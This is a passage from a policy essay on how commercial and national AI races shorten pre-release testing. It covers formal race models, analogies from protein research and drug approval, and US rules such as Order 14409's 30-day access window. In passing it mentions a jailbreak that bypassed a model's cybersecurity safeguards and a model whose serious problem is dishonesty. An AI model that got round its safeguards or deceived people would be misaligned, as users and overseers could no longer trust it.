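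Amodei discusses both commercial and national rivals in his essays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he blamed commercial incentives for a race to the bottom and warned that not building AI could leave it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". In November he again cited authoritarian states as a reason not to stop development, but he judged how far Anthropic's six-week delay had set the company back by comparing it with other American companies.

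## Why competitors test less than they would alone

Anthropic and OpenAI both argue that a company that holds back alone falls behind its rivals. How much testing a company gives up for that reason depends on how much it would lose from a week's delay and how much it would lose from a flaw.

### When a developer would stop testing

The following formula is an illustration with invented numbers. A developer has a new AI model ready and chooses T, the number of weeks to test it before release. Its expected payoff is

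V·exp(−rT) − q·L·exp(−λT)

Here V is what an immediate release would be worth to the developer, and r is the share of that value it loses with each week of delay. The AI model has a serious flaw with probability q, and L is what the developer itself would lose if testing missed the flaw, for example in lawsuits, lost customers and repairs. As before, λ is the rate at which testers find the flaw. The formula assumes that the developer can fix a flaw for free once it finds it.

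One more week of testing costs the developer about rV·exp(−rT) and saves it about λqL·exp(−λT). If λ is greater than r, the saving shrinks faster than the cost as the weeks go by, so the developer does best to stop when the two are equal:

T = ln(λqL / rV) / (λ − r)

If λqL is smaller than rV, testing costs more than it saves from the start, and the developer releases at once.

Suppose λ = 0.5, r = 0.05, q = 0.1 and L = 10V. Each week of delay costs about 5% of the release's value, and an undetected flaw costs the developer ten times the release's value. The best testing time is ln(10) / 0.45, or 5.1 weeks.

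| Situation | Testing time | Chance of releasing a serious flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5.1 weeks | 0.8% |
| The weekly loss from delay (r) doubles | 4.0 weeks | 1.3% |
| A national prize raises V by 20% | 4.7 weeks | 0.9% |
| The developer's own loss (L) doubles | 6.7 weeks | 0.4% |
| The law requires at least six weeks | 6.0 weeks | 0.5% |

A state can change any of these. It can raise V with contracts, subsidies or prizes. It can raise r by rewarding whichever company finishes first, or lower it by holding every company to the same timetable, so that a delay no longer gives a rival a head start. It can raise L through liability and fines, or lower it by shielding developers from lawsuits. It can also set a legal minimum for T, which affects only developers that would have chosen less.

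A national prize doesn't have to shorten testing if the government also punishes failure more severely. If L rises by the same 20% as V, the best testing time goes back to 5.1 weeks. But if only the first company to finish gets the prize, r rises too. With V up by 20% and r doubled, the best testing time is 3.6 weeks.

If the developer stops testing at four weeks instead of 5.1, it loses only about 2% of its payoff on average, but the chance of releasing a serious flaw rises by about three-quarters. A modest incentive to release by a particular date, such as a rival's product event, could therefore cut a test short. The six-week minimum lowers the developer's payoff by less than 1% and reduces the chance of a flawed release by about a third.

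The developer would choose a one-week test, like the one OpenAI gave GPT-4o for catastrophic risks, only after a much larger change. With the other numbers unchanged, the developer's own loss would have to fall from ten times the value of the release to about 1.6 times.

Rivals mostly affect r. Customers who find nothing new from one company may sign up with another and stay there. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) gives some reasons they stay: a company with more users gets more data for improving its model, and an AI agent that has learned a customer's habits is inconvenient to replace.

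Rivals can also reduce V by taking some customers no matter how early the developer launches, and a developer with less to gain has less reason to take a risk. If a rival takes a fifth of V and doubles r, the best testing time is 4.6 weeks, still shorter than for a developer alone. If the rival takes half of V, the best testing time stays above 5.1 weeks no matter how high r is. Competition therefore shortens testing when winning customers depends on launch dates, and may lengthen it when the market would be split regardless of them.

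A developer without rivals can also test too little, because L covers only its own losses. If society's loss from a flaw were ten times the developer's, and only the developer gained from the release, the best testing time for society would be 10.2 weeks. But customers gain too. Choi and colleagues find that, for a company without rivals, private and social incentives match only if the ratio of harm to others to the company's own liability equals the ratio of customers' benefit to the company's profit. The same condition holds in the formula above, because the testing time depends on the ratio of L to V.

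### Racing for a single prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to be any value between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winning team's safety level is the probability that its AI succeeds rather than causing a disaster.

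A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 1 therefore finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster, while a team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level s slightly, its chance of winning rises by the reduction divided by μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s times e. The reduction also makes disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n with n teams. The gain and the added risk balance at s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is above 1, the team chooses full safety.

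The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive for this and two other cases give the following chances of disaster when μ is 1.

| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Each team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

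Lower enmity between teams always reduces the chance of disaster, and adding teams usually increases it. But adding teams can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. For example, when μ, the importance of skill relative to risk-taking, is 6 and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

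The percentages are no guide to actual AI launches, because the model assumes that safety slows a team down so much. At μ = 1, a team that chooses full safety falls back by the whole difference in capability between the strongest and weakest possible teams. Testing delays a real developer by weeks. If the leading US companies are a few months apart, as Amodei estimates, a month of testing uses up a noticeable part of a lead but seldom all of it. A higher μ, and therefore a lower risk, is then more realistic.

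The team with the highest score always wins in this model. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of the set-up for a race between two states but adds luck. A number called decisiveness measures how reliably the better performer wins. At a decisiveness of 6, for example, a state whose performance is 0.1 ahead wins about 65% of the time. Risk generally rises with decisiveness, because cutting corners does less to improve a state's chances when luck has more influence on the result.

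They illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the US and British governments were much more confident that they could build a bomb. The United States then spent heavily to build one quickly, and carried out the first test in 1945 even though some of its physicists still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere.

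New frontier AI models mostly improve on earlier ones, so a company can be fairly sure that more effort will bring its launch forward. But a slightly earlier launch rarely decides which company wins the market, because customers can switch when a better model appears. Company leaders who believe this have less reason to cut testing.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser can cause a disaster. This is closer to AI, where several companies release frontier models and any of them could do harm. Each state then bears the full disadvantage of its own caution but controls only part of the danger. If neither state knows its capability, enmity is 0.9 and both contribute equally to the danger, each puts in up to 45% less safety effort than when only the winner matters.

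### Sharing the danger with rivals

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates the effect of this shared danger from the effect of competing for the prize. In the model, three labs choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable while AI takes over AI research. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out what all three stand to gain. Under a common rule for all three, a month's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the cumulative hazard, a running total of the risk, by at least 0.0025. A lab racing the others slows down only for a reduction of at least 0.083, 33 times as much. Of the difference, 0.005 comes from each lab counting only its own part of the danger, and 0.075 comes from competing for the prize.

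In Gan's main example, the racing labs get through the period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, while under the common rule they would take 69 months with a 6% chance. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then set the strength of the contest so that the labs would choose to race at that speed. The calculation shows how strong commercial rivalry would have to be to produce such a race, but it is not independent evidence that rivalry is that strong.

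The contest's share of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule also depends on the order in which Gan makes the changes. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap. If each lab must first count all the danger its own research adds, the contest accounts for only 39%.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more companies share the same total resources, they put a larger fraction into speed. If there are enough companies, they keep racing even though they expect success to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a company would suffer from a catastrophe caused by a rival whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

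A company may also hurry because it thinks its rivals are careless. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this "benevolent preemption" and warns that the danger to everyone grows if several companies reason this way. This reasoning would act like a higher r in the testing formula, since each week of delay would seem to give a less careful company a better chance of arriving first.

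None of these models has a separate stage for testing before release, though the one by Choi and colleagues comes closer. In it, two companies each have an AI that may be unsafe. Each can release its AI now or spend the first period beta testing, which gives an imperfect signal of whether the AI is safe. A company that releases while its rival waits gets a larger share of the market.

Both companies may then release earlier than would maximise their joint profits. This is more likely when their AIs tend to have the same flaws. If one AI is safe, the other probably is too, so a company that waits will probably face a healthy rival that already has the customers. Sometimes both release early only because each expects the other to, and each would have waited if it had expected the other to wait.

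Competition can also make companies wait too long. If a rival's release would reveal whether both AIs are safe, each company has a reason to let the other go first. Choi and colleagues find that as the chance of an unsafe AI rises, the main problem changes from releasing too early to releasing too late, and finally disappears because everyone waits anyway. Their analysis assumes that companies can withdraw an unsafe AI and so prevent further harm, but a developer can't do this after publishing a model's weights.

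Better testing methods also reduce risk less than they could. In the testing formula, doubling λ to 1 cuts the best testing time from 5.1 weeks to 3.2. The chance of releasing a serious flaw falls from 0.8% to 0.4%, but it would have fallen to 0.06% with 5.1 weeks of testing. Gan finds that making safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if the labs kept the same speed, but they speed up and it falls only to 66%. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* models two states racing for a risky technology. In that model, extra risk-taking can cancel the gain altogether, because a state that has held back its most dangerous technology may start using it once it becomes a little safer.

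### Whether a clear lead makes the leader safer

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that knows how far ahead it is chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity, up to full safety. With enmity at 0.5, a lead of 0.1 gives a safety level of 20%, and a lead of 0.5 or more gives full safety. Anthropic's promise to delay a highly capable model if the company has a clear lead similarly makes caution depend on being ahead.

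*Safety Not Guaranteed* focuses more on the side that is behind. In its model, states learn to use a risky technology more safely over time, and each decides whether to use it now or wait. If the two are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is too weak to have much chance, the laggard doesn't use the technology unless it catches up. A wide gap is then safer than a close race. But if they are very hostile and the laggard isn't far behind, it risks using the technology while still behind, and the shared danger falls if it catches up. A country that extends its lead over a determined rival might therefore become more careful itself but make the rival less careful.

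Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, add a reason why even a leader might not slow down. In their model, two companies both face a danger once the more advanced one gets ahead of a safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and rises at a steady rate. A leader only a little above the threshold may pause and let its rival catch up, but one far above it keeps racing to protect its lead because waiting for safety research would take too long.

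Some experimental evidence supports the idea that laggards take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and players also responded to their opponent's earlier moves. Under the rules given in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), an unsafe move advances a company by 1.5 steps per round and a safe one by 1 step. The unsafe move also earns 1.4 points more, whatever the opponent does, and its only drawback is a growing risk to the company itself. With such a large reward for taking risks, the total number of unsafe moves is weak evidence about how AI companies behave. The difference between leaders and laggards is more informative, because both faced the same payoffs.

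### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, and that information often makes a race more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues agree that ignorance is safest, but find that openness between rivals leads some states to discover that they are far apart and compete less, and others to discover that they are close and cut corners. In their main example, openness is more dangerous than secrecy only when decisiveness is above about 6.

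Emery-Xu and colleagues also give historical examples. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own quickly. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had only four, while it had 40 itself. Secrecy made that race worse. In the space race, by contrast, the United States learned from the launch of Sputnik that it was narrowly behind, and it hurried to put up a satellite of its own. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases can't also serve as a test of it.

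Fudenberg and Koh favor openness more strongly. The longer a company can hide its progress, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the harder it is for either to trust the other to go slowly. Their conclusion differs from Armstrong's largely because of timing. Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once, so they can use information only to judge whether cutting corners would benefit them. Fudenberg and Koh's companies keep adjusting their speed, so they can also use information to respond when a rival breaks a tacit agreement. AI companies release several models a year and watch each other closely, which makes Fudenberg and Koh's assumption more realistic, although some of their progress stays hidden because they use unreleased models internally.

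In the same model, two careful companies can restrain each other without any law, but only if the danger is great enough. If the danger is low, they always race. At intermediate levels, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each company expects of the other. In one worked example at that level, both companies would do better if both slowed down. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced too, which is enough to keep the race going.

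Models differ on whether one company can get its rivals to slow down by doing so first. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a company can convincingly commit to a slower and safer approach, its rivals should slow down as well. In Gan's model, rivals speed up when the prize is small compared with what the labs would earn anyway, and slow down when it is large. With Gan's main numbers, rivals don't respond to a small amount of restraint, and they slow only part of the way in response to a large amount. Amodei's claim that a leading company can raise its rivals' standards therefore has some support in theory, but it needs evidence from actual companies.

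### Hurried work on protein structures

Research on the shapes of proteins offers better data than AI does. Structural biologists work out a protein's shape from the way its crystals scatter X-rays, and they compete to publish first. They deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, a public database that gives each structure objective quality scores. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, describe a choice much like the one in the testing formula. A scientist who keeps working on a structure improves it but runs a greater risk that someone else will publish it first.

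Hill and Stein estimated how important each protein structure looked before anyone had solved it. The more promising structures attracted more competition, and scientists finished them faster but produced lower-quality results. Hill and Stein put the cost of bringing these structures up to standard at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the Protein Data Bank began in 1971.

Hill and Stein tested whether work on important proteins was worse only because those proteins are harder to study. They looked at scientists whose jobs made them less concerned with publishing first. If difficulty were the whole explanation, these scientists' work on important proteins should have suffered just as much, but it suffered less. This is good evidence that racing lowered quality. Clancy, reviewing the research, also takes it as a sign that different incentives can prevent the problem.

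The prize for being first does not have to be enormous for competitors to test less. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023), Hill and Stein found that scientists who won races to publish first got more of the attention, but not all of it. Teams that lost were only 2.6% less likely to publish at all. Scientists may have feared a larger penalty, and AI companies could likewise overestimate the penalty for launching a few weeks after a rival.

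The comparison with AI has limits. A poor protein structure mostly wastes other scientists' time, and someone can improve it later. An AI company risks lawsuits and a public disaster, so its L should be higher relative to V, which gives it more reason to be careful. But anyone can look up the quality score of a protein structure, whereas customers can't easily see how well a company tested its model.

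### Drug approvals close to a deadline

Carpenter, Avorn and Zucker studied drug approvals under fixed deadlines. In 1992 Congress passed a law that gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deadlines for reviewing new drugs. By the time of the study, the agency was promising to decide on 90% of them within ten months, or six months for priority drugs, although no law required it to meet these deadlines. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

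The researchers compared the approval times of all the new kinds of drug that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004 to see whether timing changed after the deadlines took effect (Harvard Magazine, *Prescription for Error?*, 2008). Carpenter told the Harvard News Office (2008) that the FDA approved many drugs just before the deadline.

Those drugs later had more problems. In Outsourcing-Pharma's *FDA deadlines compromise drug safety* (2008), Carpenter gives the main results:

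| Later event | How much more likely for drugs approved just before the deadline |
|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 2 to 3 times |
| New "black box" warning, added to the label | 2 to 7 times |
| Change in manufacture | 2 times |
| Withdrawal by the maker because of weak demand | 2 to 7 times |

The FDA immediately disputed the findings, and Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reported that the agency was preparing a rebuttal. Another possible explanation is that reviewers take longest over the drugs they doubt most, so these drugs cluster at the deadline and would have caused more trouble even with another month of review. The researchers' comparison with drugs that got more time weakens this explanation, since difficult cases also run past the deadline. But the finding of weak demand supports it. A hurried safety review wouldn't obviously make doctors less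 interested in a drug, so the drugs approved near the deadline may have differed in other ways.

The withdrawal figure is also relative, so withdrawals can still be rare even when their chance triples, and patients gain when a good drug reaches them sooner. The study is therefore better evidence that deadlines can distort a review than that they do net harm.

The FDA has no rivals and doesn't sell the drugs it reviews. If its deadlines did lead to worse decisions, a fixed date can weaken a safety check even without competition. OpenAI's GPT-4o testers also had to work to a fixed date. Competition may have influenced the choice of date, but a company could ease some of the pressure on its testers by announcing a launch only after it has the test results, even if its rivals change nothing.

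Nobody has yet studied AI launches in the way Hill and Stein studied proteins. A researcher would need a measure of testing depth for many launches and a forecast of each model's commercial importance made before its release. Frontier companies publish too little about their testing to measure its depth. A group of developers with little to gain from being first would also help, but it is hard to think of a frontier developer that fits that description.

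## How the race with China entered US rules on testing time

A government can affect how long developers test their models by changing their incentives to delay release or by asking for access to a model before release. Since January 2025, the US government has dropped a requirement that developers report safety tests and warned that delay would help China. It then asked developers for up to 30 days of access to their most capable models before release.

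### From required reports to voluntary tests

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the most powerful models to share the results of their safety tests with the government. Donald Trump repealed it in January 2025. He scrapped many of Biden's AI rules within hours of returning to office, according to *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026).

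The repeal ended developers' duty to report test results, but the order had never set a minimum testing time. The order was in force in May 2024, when OpenAI compressed GPT-4o's catastrophic-risk tests into one week, although GPT-4o may have been trained with too little computing power for the duty to apply. Developers that must report their results have some reason to test properly, so the repeal may have weakened testing a little, but the problem of shortened testing began before the repeal.

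Trump also told his agencies to plan how the United States would stay dominant in AI. The result was the AI Action Plan of July 2025, whose full title begins *Winning the Race*. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) calls it a blueprint for faster innovation with less federal scrutiny.

Government testing continued under the plan. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first testing agreements in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, renegotiated those agreements to fit the plan and added Google, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave CAISI versions with weaker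 safeguards or none, which makes it easier to find out what a model can do.

NIST, CAISI's parent agency, wrote that the agreements also help the government understand "the state of international AI competition". A government that wants to lead in AI therefore has its own reason to test models early. But NIST did not announce how many days CAISI would get to test each model.

### The signing Trump cancelled

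After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, the White House drafted an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Under the draft, the government would invite developers to give it access to powerful models up to 90 days before anyone else outside the company received them. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR.

The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony on 21 May. It cancelled the event about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead".

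David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had called him that morning and reportedly passed on industry fears that a voluntary review would turn into a licensing system, slow American companies and hand China the lead. The Washington Times (2026) adds that Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk reportedly spoke to Trump before the cancellation, but it doesn't report what they told him. One source that Frazier and Rozenshtein cite explained the cancellation more simply, saying that Trump "just hates regulation".

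The 90 days also worried companies for reasons unrelated to China. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the draft, accept that a company taking part would launch later than one that didn't. The competitor that gained could be another San Francisco company.

Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, revived the order with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that executives at several of the largest AI companies had told the administration it couldn't put off an order forever, because their models kept getting more powerful. Officials worked through the weekend and met on Monday 1 June, with Sacks on the phone. Trump approved the order that night, once he felt enough of the industry would accept 30 days, and signed it the next day without a ceremony.

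Besides the shorter period, BGR found only one notable change to the text, a formal role for the Secretary of Commerce in the consultations. Observers disagreed about who had won. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico calling the cut the industry's "latest victory". BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought Sacks had won on timing but "lost the war", because Trump had signed practically the same document.

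### What Order 14409 allows

The key passage of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers "would be able to" ask whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early.

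The order allows the government access for "up to 30 days". This is a maximum, so a developer that offers three days still complies. If training overruns, nothing in the order stops the developer from cutting the government's time to meet its launch date.

Under the order, the period is the 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", although press reports, including WIRED's, generally describe it as 30 days before public release. If partners get the model several weeks before the public, as they did with Mythos-class models, the government's first access could come much more than 30 days before public release. But the order sets no minimum gap between the two releases, so a developer could release the model publicly one day after giving it to partners.

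The framework covers models based only on their cyber capabilities. It would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking. It also would not cover a model like GPT-6.1 Astra if dishonesty were its only serious problem. CAISI can still examine such models under its own agreements.

The order gives the government no power to stop a release. It rules out using the relevant section to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A developer doesn't have to wait for the government's findings, fix any problems the government finds or publish the results. Just Security points out that the president could not lawfully have imposed licensing without an existing law to rely on or a new one from Congress.

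The order does not mention China, but it refers to America's "global AI dominance" and to deploying the best and most secure technology "rapidly", and it repeats the administration's refusal to stifle innovation with burdensome regulation. The argument about China affected the length of the review more than the order's wording.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test to decide which models are covered. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official sets the standard and applies it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes adding independent assessors from federally funded research centres, and concedes that this would take extra time. Because the test is classified, outsiders studying testing time also can't tell whether a model released without a government review should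 have had one.

### How much the other 60 days were worth

The invented rates from earlier sections give a rough idea of what the cut might mean. In the table, testers find an easy flaw at a rate of 0.5 per week and a hard one at 0.1 per week, and a developer loses 5% of a release's value with each week of delay.

| Government access | Chance of finding the easy flaw | Chance of finding the hard flaw | Value lost if the launch waits that long |
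|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 63% | 18% | 10% |
| 30 days | 88% | 35% | 19% |
| 90 days | over 99% | 72% | 47% |

On these numbers, the cut from 90 days to 30 matters mainly for flaws that are hard to find, and the companies' objection to 90 days is understandable. However, the last column overstates the delay, because the government can test while the developer finishes its own checks. Only the part of the 30 days that falls after the planned launch date delays the release.

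The government might also have lacked the staff to use 90 days well. Frazier and Rozenshtein doubt that CAISI could review every model in the queue, and cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who observed that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that pace, the government would be reviewing about six models at once with a 90-day period and about two with a 30-day period. A team of 30 people could assign five to each model for 90 days or 15 to each for 30 days, which is 450 person-days per model either way. If staffing is the main limit, the shorter period loses little except on steps that must be done in sequence, such as retesting repaired safeguards.

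Thirty days is also long for outside testing. It would meet the EU's guideline for most model evaluations and is longer than METR had with o3 or GPT-5. Some opponents of mandatory review had suggested a similar period. The James Madison Institute, which warned that a regulatory choke point would become a political tool, preferred that companies voluntarily share new capabilities with CAISI "a few weeks" before release.

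### Two interventions outside the order

Within a month of signing, the administration had twice restricted a model without using the framework, which didn't exist yet.

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department applied export controls to it and to Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but in practice everyone lost access. Garekar reports that the models were unavailable for a couple of weeks and that officials feared users could bypass the models' cybersecurity safeguards.

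A jailbreak report from Amazon apparently prompted the decision. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary" because it was not based on a formal testing process or an agreed threshold for danger. Export-control law may also be a poor fit for the case, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog.

In the formula for a developer's best testing time, an intervention like this raises L, the developer's own loss from a missed flaw. A company that could lose its newest product three days after launch has good reason to look harder for jailbreaks beforehand. The incentive would be stronger if the company knew what the government considered a failure. The Foundation for American Innovation argues in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements.

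The release of GPT-5.6 is the best measure of the government's effect on timing. Sam Altman wrote on 26 June that OpenAI had planned an open launch that day but was starting with a limited preview at the government's request, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, and OpenAI released the model the next day, 13 days later than planned.

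The request delayed general release by 13 days, which gave OpenAI's private testing companies over 50% more time before the public got the model. Axios reported that officials wanted the delay for security reasons while they built their testing framework. The extra time for outside testers was a by-product.

The Center for American Progress regards the two cases together as de facto licensing. It objects that one president can restrict a model in secret, with no published standard and no clear route to a court. It doesn't object to the government restricting a dangerous model, and accepts that another administration might also have restricted Mythos. OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic when it agreed to the preview, so its agreement was less voluntary than it looks.

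### The framework nobody published

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the framework. An official confirmed on 3 August that it was finished, and more than a dozen companies discussed it at the White House the next day. But *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that those present were still considering another meeting to settle details.

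The White House did not publish its AI vetting plan. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the plan, who said it would not cover open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. These models were less capable than the best American closed models, which is a reason to review them later. But that doesn't seem to justify exempting them altogether, since their developers can't recall them after release. The exemption also spares open-weight developers any delay, which puts companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic at a disadvantage.

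Stan (2026) reported on 9 September, in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, that more than 25 organisations from the left and right had asked the White House to release the framework. Only selected companies had seen it, and officials had largely left out smaller and open-source developers. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that basic matters remained unclear, including which models it covered.

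No developer appears to have announced a review under the framework. GPT-6 Astra would have been an obvious candidate, since it was a closed model with exceptional cyber abilities and came out a month after officials finished the document. If the government did review it, the public doesn't know how long the review took. The framework limits reviews to 30 days, but outsiders can't tell how long they usually take or whether they happen at all.

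### The slowdown Trump refused

By September, several industry leaders were asking for more delay than the order allowed. On 12 September, Dario Amodei called for companies to slow down together so that safety work could catch up. He wanted democratic governments to coordinate standards and negotiate with authoritarian states such as China. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him, and Garekar reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated agreement.

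Trump said the next day that there could be guardrails, but that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins" (ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026)). On 14 September he called the concerns "a hoax" in a phone call to Jensen Huang, who also considers the risks overblown and whose company, Nvidia, sells the chips that AI developers need.

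Sacks argued instead that Amodei should slow down if he found his own unreleased models frightening, and told him to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Sacks suspected that Anthropic wanted rules that would hold back newer rivals, and that it feared lawsuits over a damaging cyberattack.

Companies can pause on their own, as Anthropic and OpenAI had recently done for some weeks. But Amodei was asking the government to change the terms on which companies compete, which no single company can do. If Sacks is right about lawsuits, liability already gives developers a selfish reason to test for longer, which is mildly encouraging.

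On 29 September Trump had lunch with Amodei, Musk, Huang and other executives at the White House. He promised to "never stifle" AI and said the country was "leading by a lot" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*). Later that day he announced that he and the executives had signed a voluntary accord that included internal and external reviews of AI. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* describes the accord as a set of safety standards. A company that broke a moral commitment would face embarrassment but no legal penalty. The first reports did not specify how long the reviews would take.

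A large lead over China should make a month of testing easier to accept. Trump treated the lead as a reason to avoid any delay, which makes sense only if the lead is fragile or if holding back a release would shrink it a lot. Under Order 14409, a company can keep training its next model during the 30 days, and the government has the current one, so the delay doesn't make the country's best AI any worse. It does mean some lost sales and less time for businesses to use the model, which could slow progress over many launches. A coordinated slowdown in development, which Amodei wanted, would reduce the lead more directly.

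### Did talk of China shorten testing?

The May episode is unusually direct evidence that race rhetoric can affect testing time. Trump cancelled an order that invited companies to share their models for up to 90 days, citing the US lead over China. Twelve days later, he signed nearly the same order with the limit cut to 30 days.

But nothing about China is known to have changed in those 12 days. If 90 days endangered the US lead, 30 days would have endangered it too, though less. Enough companies had come to accept 30 days, and WIRED's sources say this persuaded Trump. The companies' commercial interests therefore probably did more than the argument about China to determine the figure. That argument gave their objection more weight with a president who cared about the lead, and may have kept the whole system voluntary.

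It is also unclear how much testing time was lost, because the 90 days in the draft was a voluntary maximum, and companies could have offered only 14. Nobody has identified a launch that had less testing because of the change.

Another reading of the episode is that an administration committed to leading the world in AI created a review that Biden's order hadn't contained. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed Trump's order but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled" (quoted by O'Brien). His complaint is fair about the general direction, although Biden's order required reports and Trump's invites access to the model itself. The review was also only partly new, because CAISI had tested unreleased models for years. The order mainly added a set number of days for testing, a larger role for the NSA and an official stage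 for trusted partners.

Signing the order may have made it easier to discuss the race with China. According to WIRED, Bessent had put off exploring talks with China about a similar cross-border framework until the administration settled its own policy, and the order allowed him to begin.

The rhetoric about racing China seems to have lowered the maximum time allowed for testing and helped to prevent a required minimum. But the same administration delayed GPT-5.6 by 13 days, the one delay we can measure, less than six weeks after Trump had worried about getting in the way. Officials were evidently willing to hold back a particular model that alarmed them, but much less willing to promise time for testing before they knew what a model could do, which is when a fixed testing window would be most useful.

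### Proposals for firmer rules

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three major bills on frontier AI, Transformer reported that month, but none had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The bills would not override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|
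| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Places government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

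The MONITOR Act would affect testing time most directly, because a developer couldn't release a model until the regulator approved it. A company that expected a refusal would have a strong reason to test thoroughly before applying. The regulator could also come under pressure, as the FDA may have from its drug deadlines, and a president worried about China could push for quick decisions.

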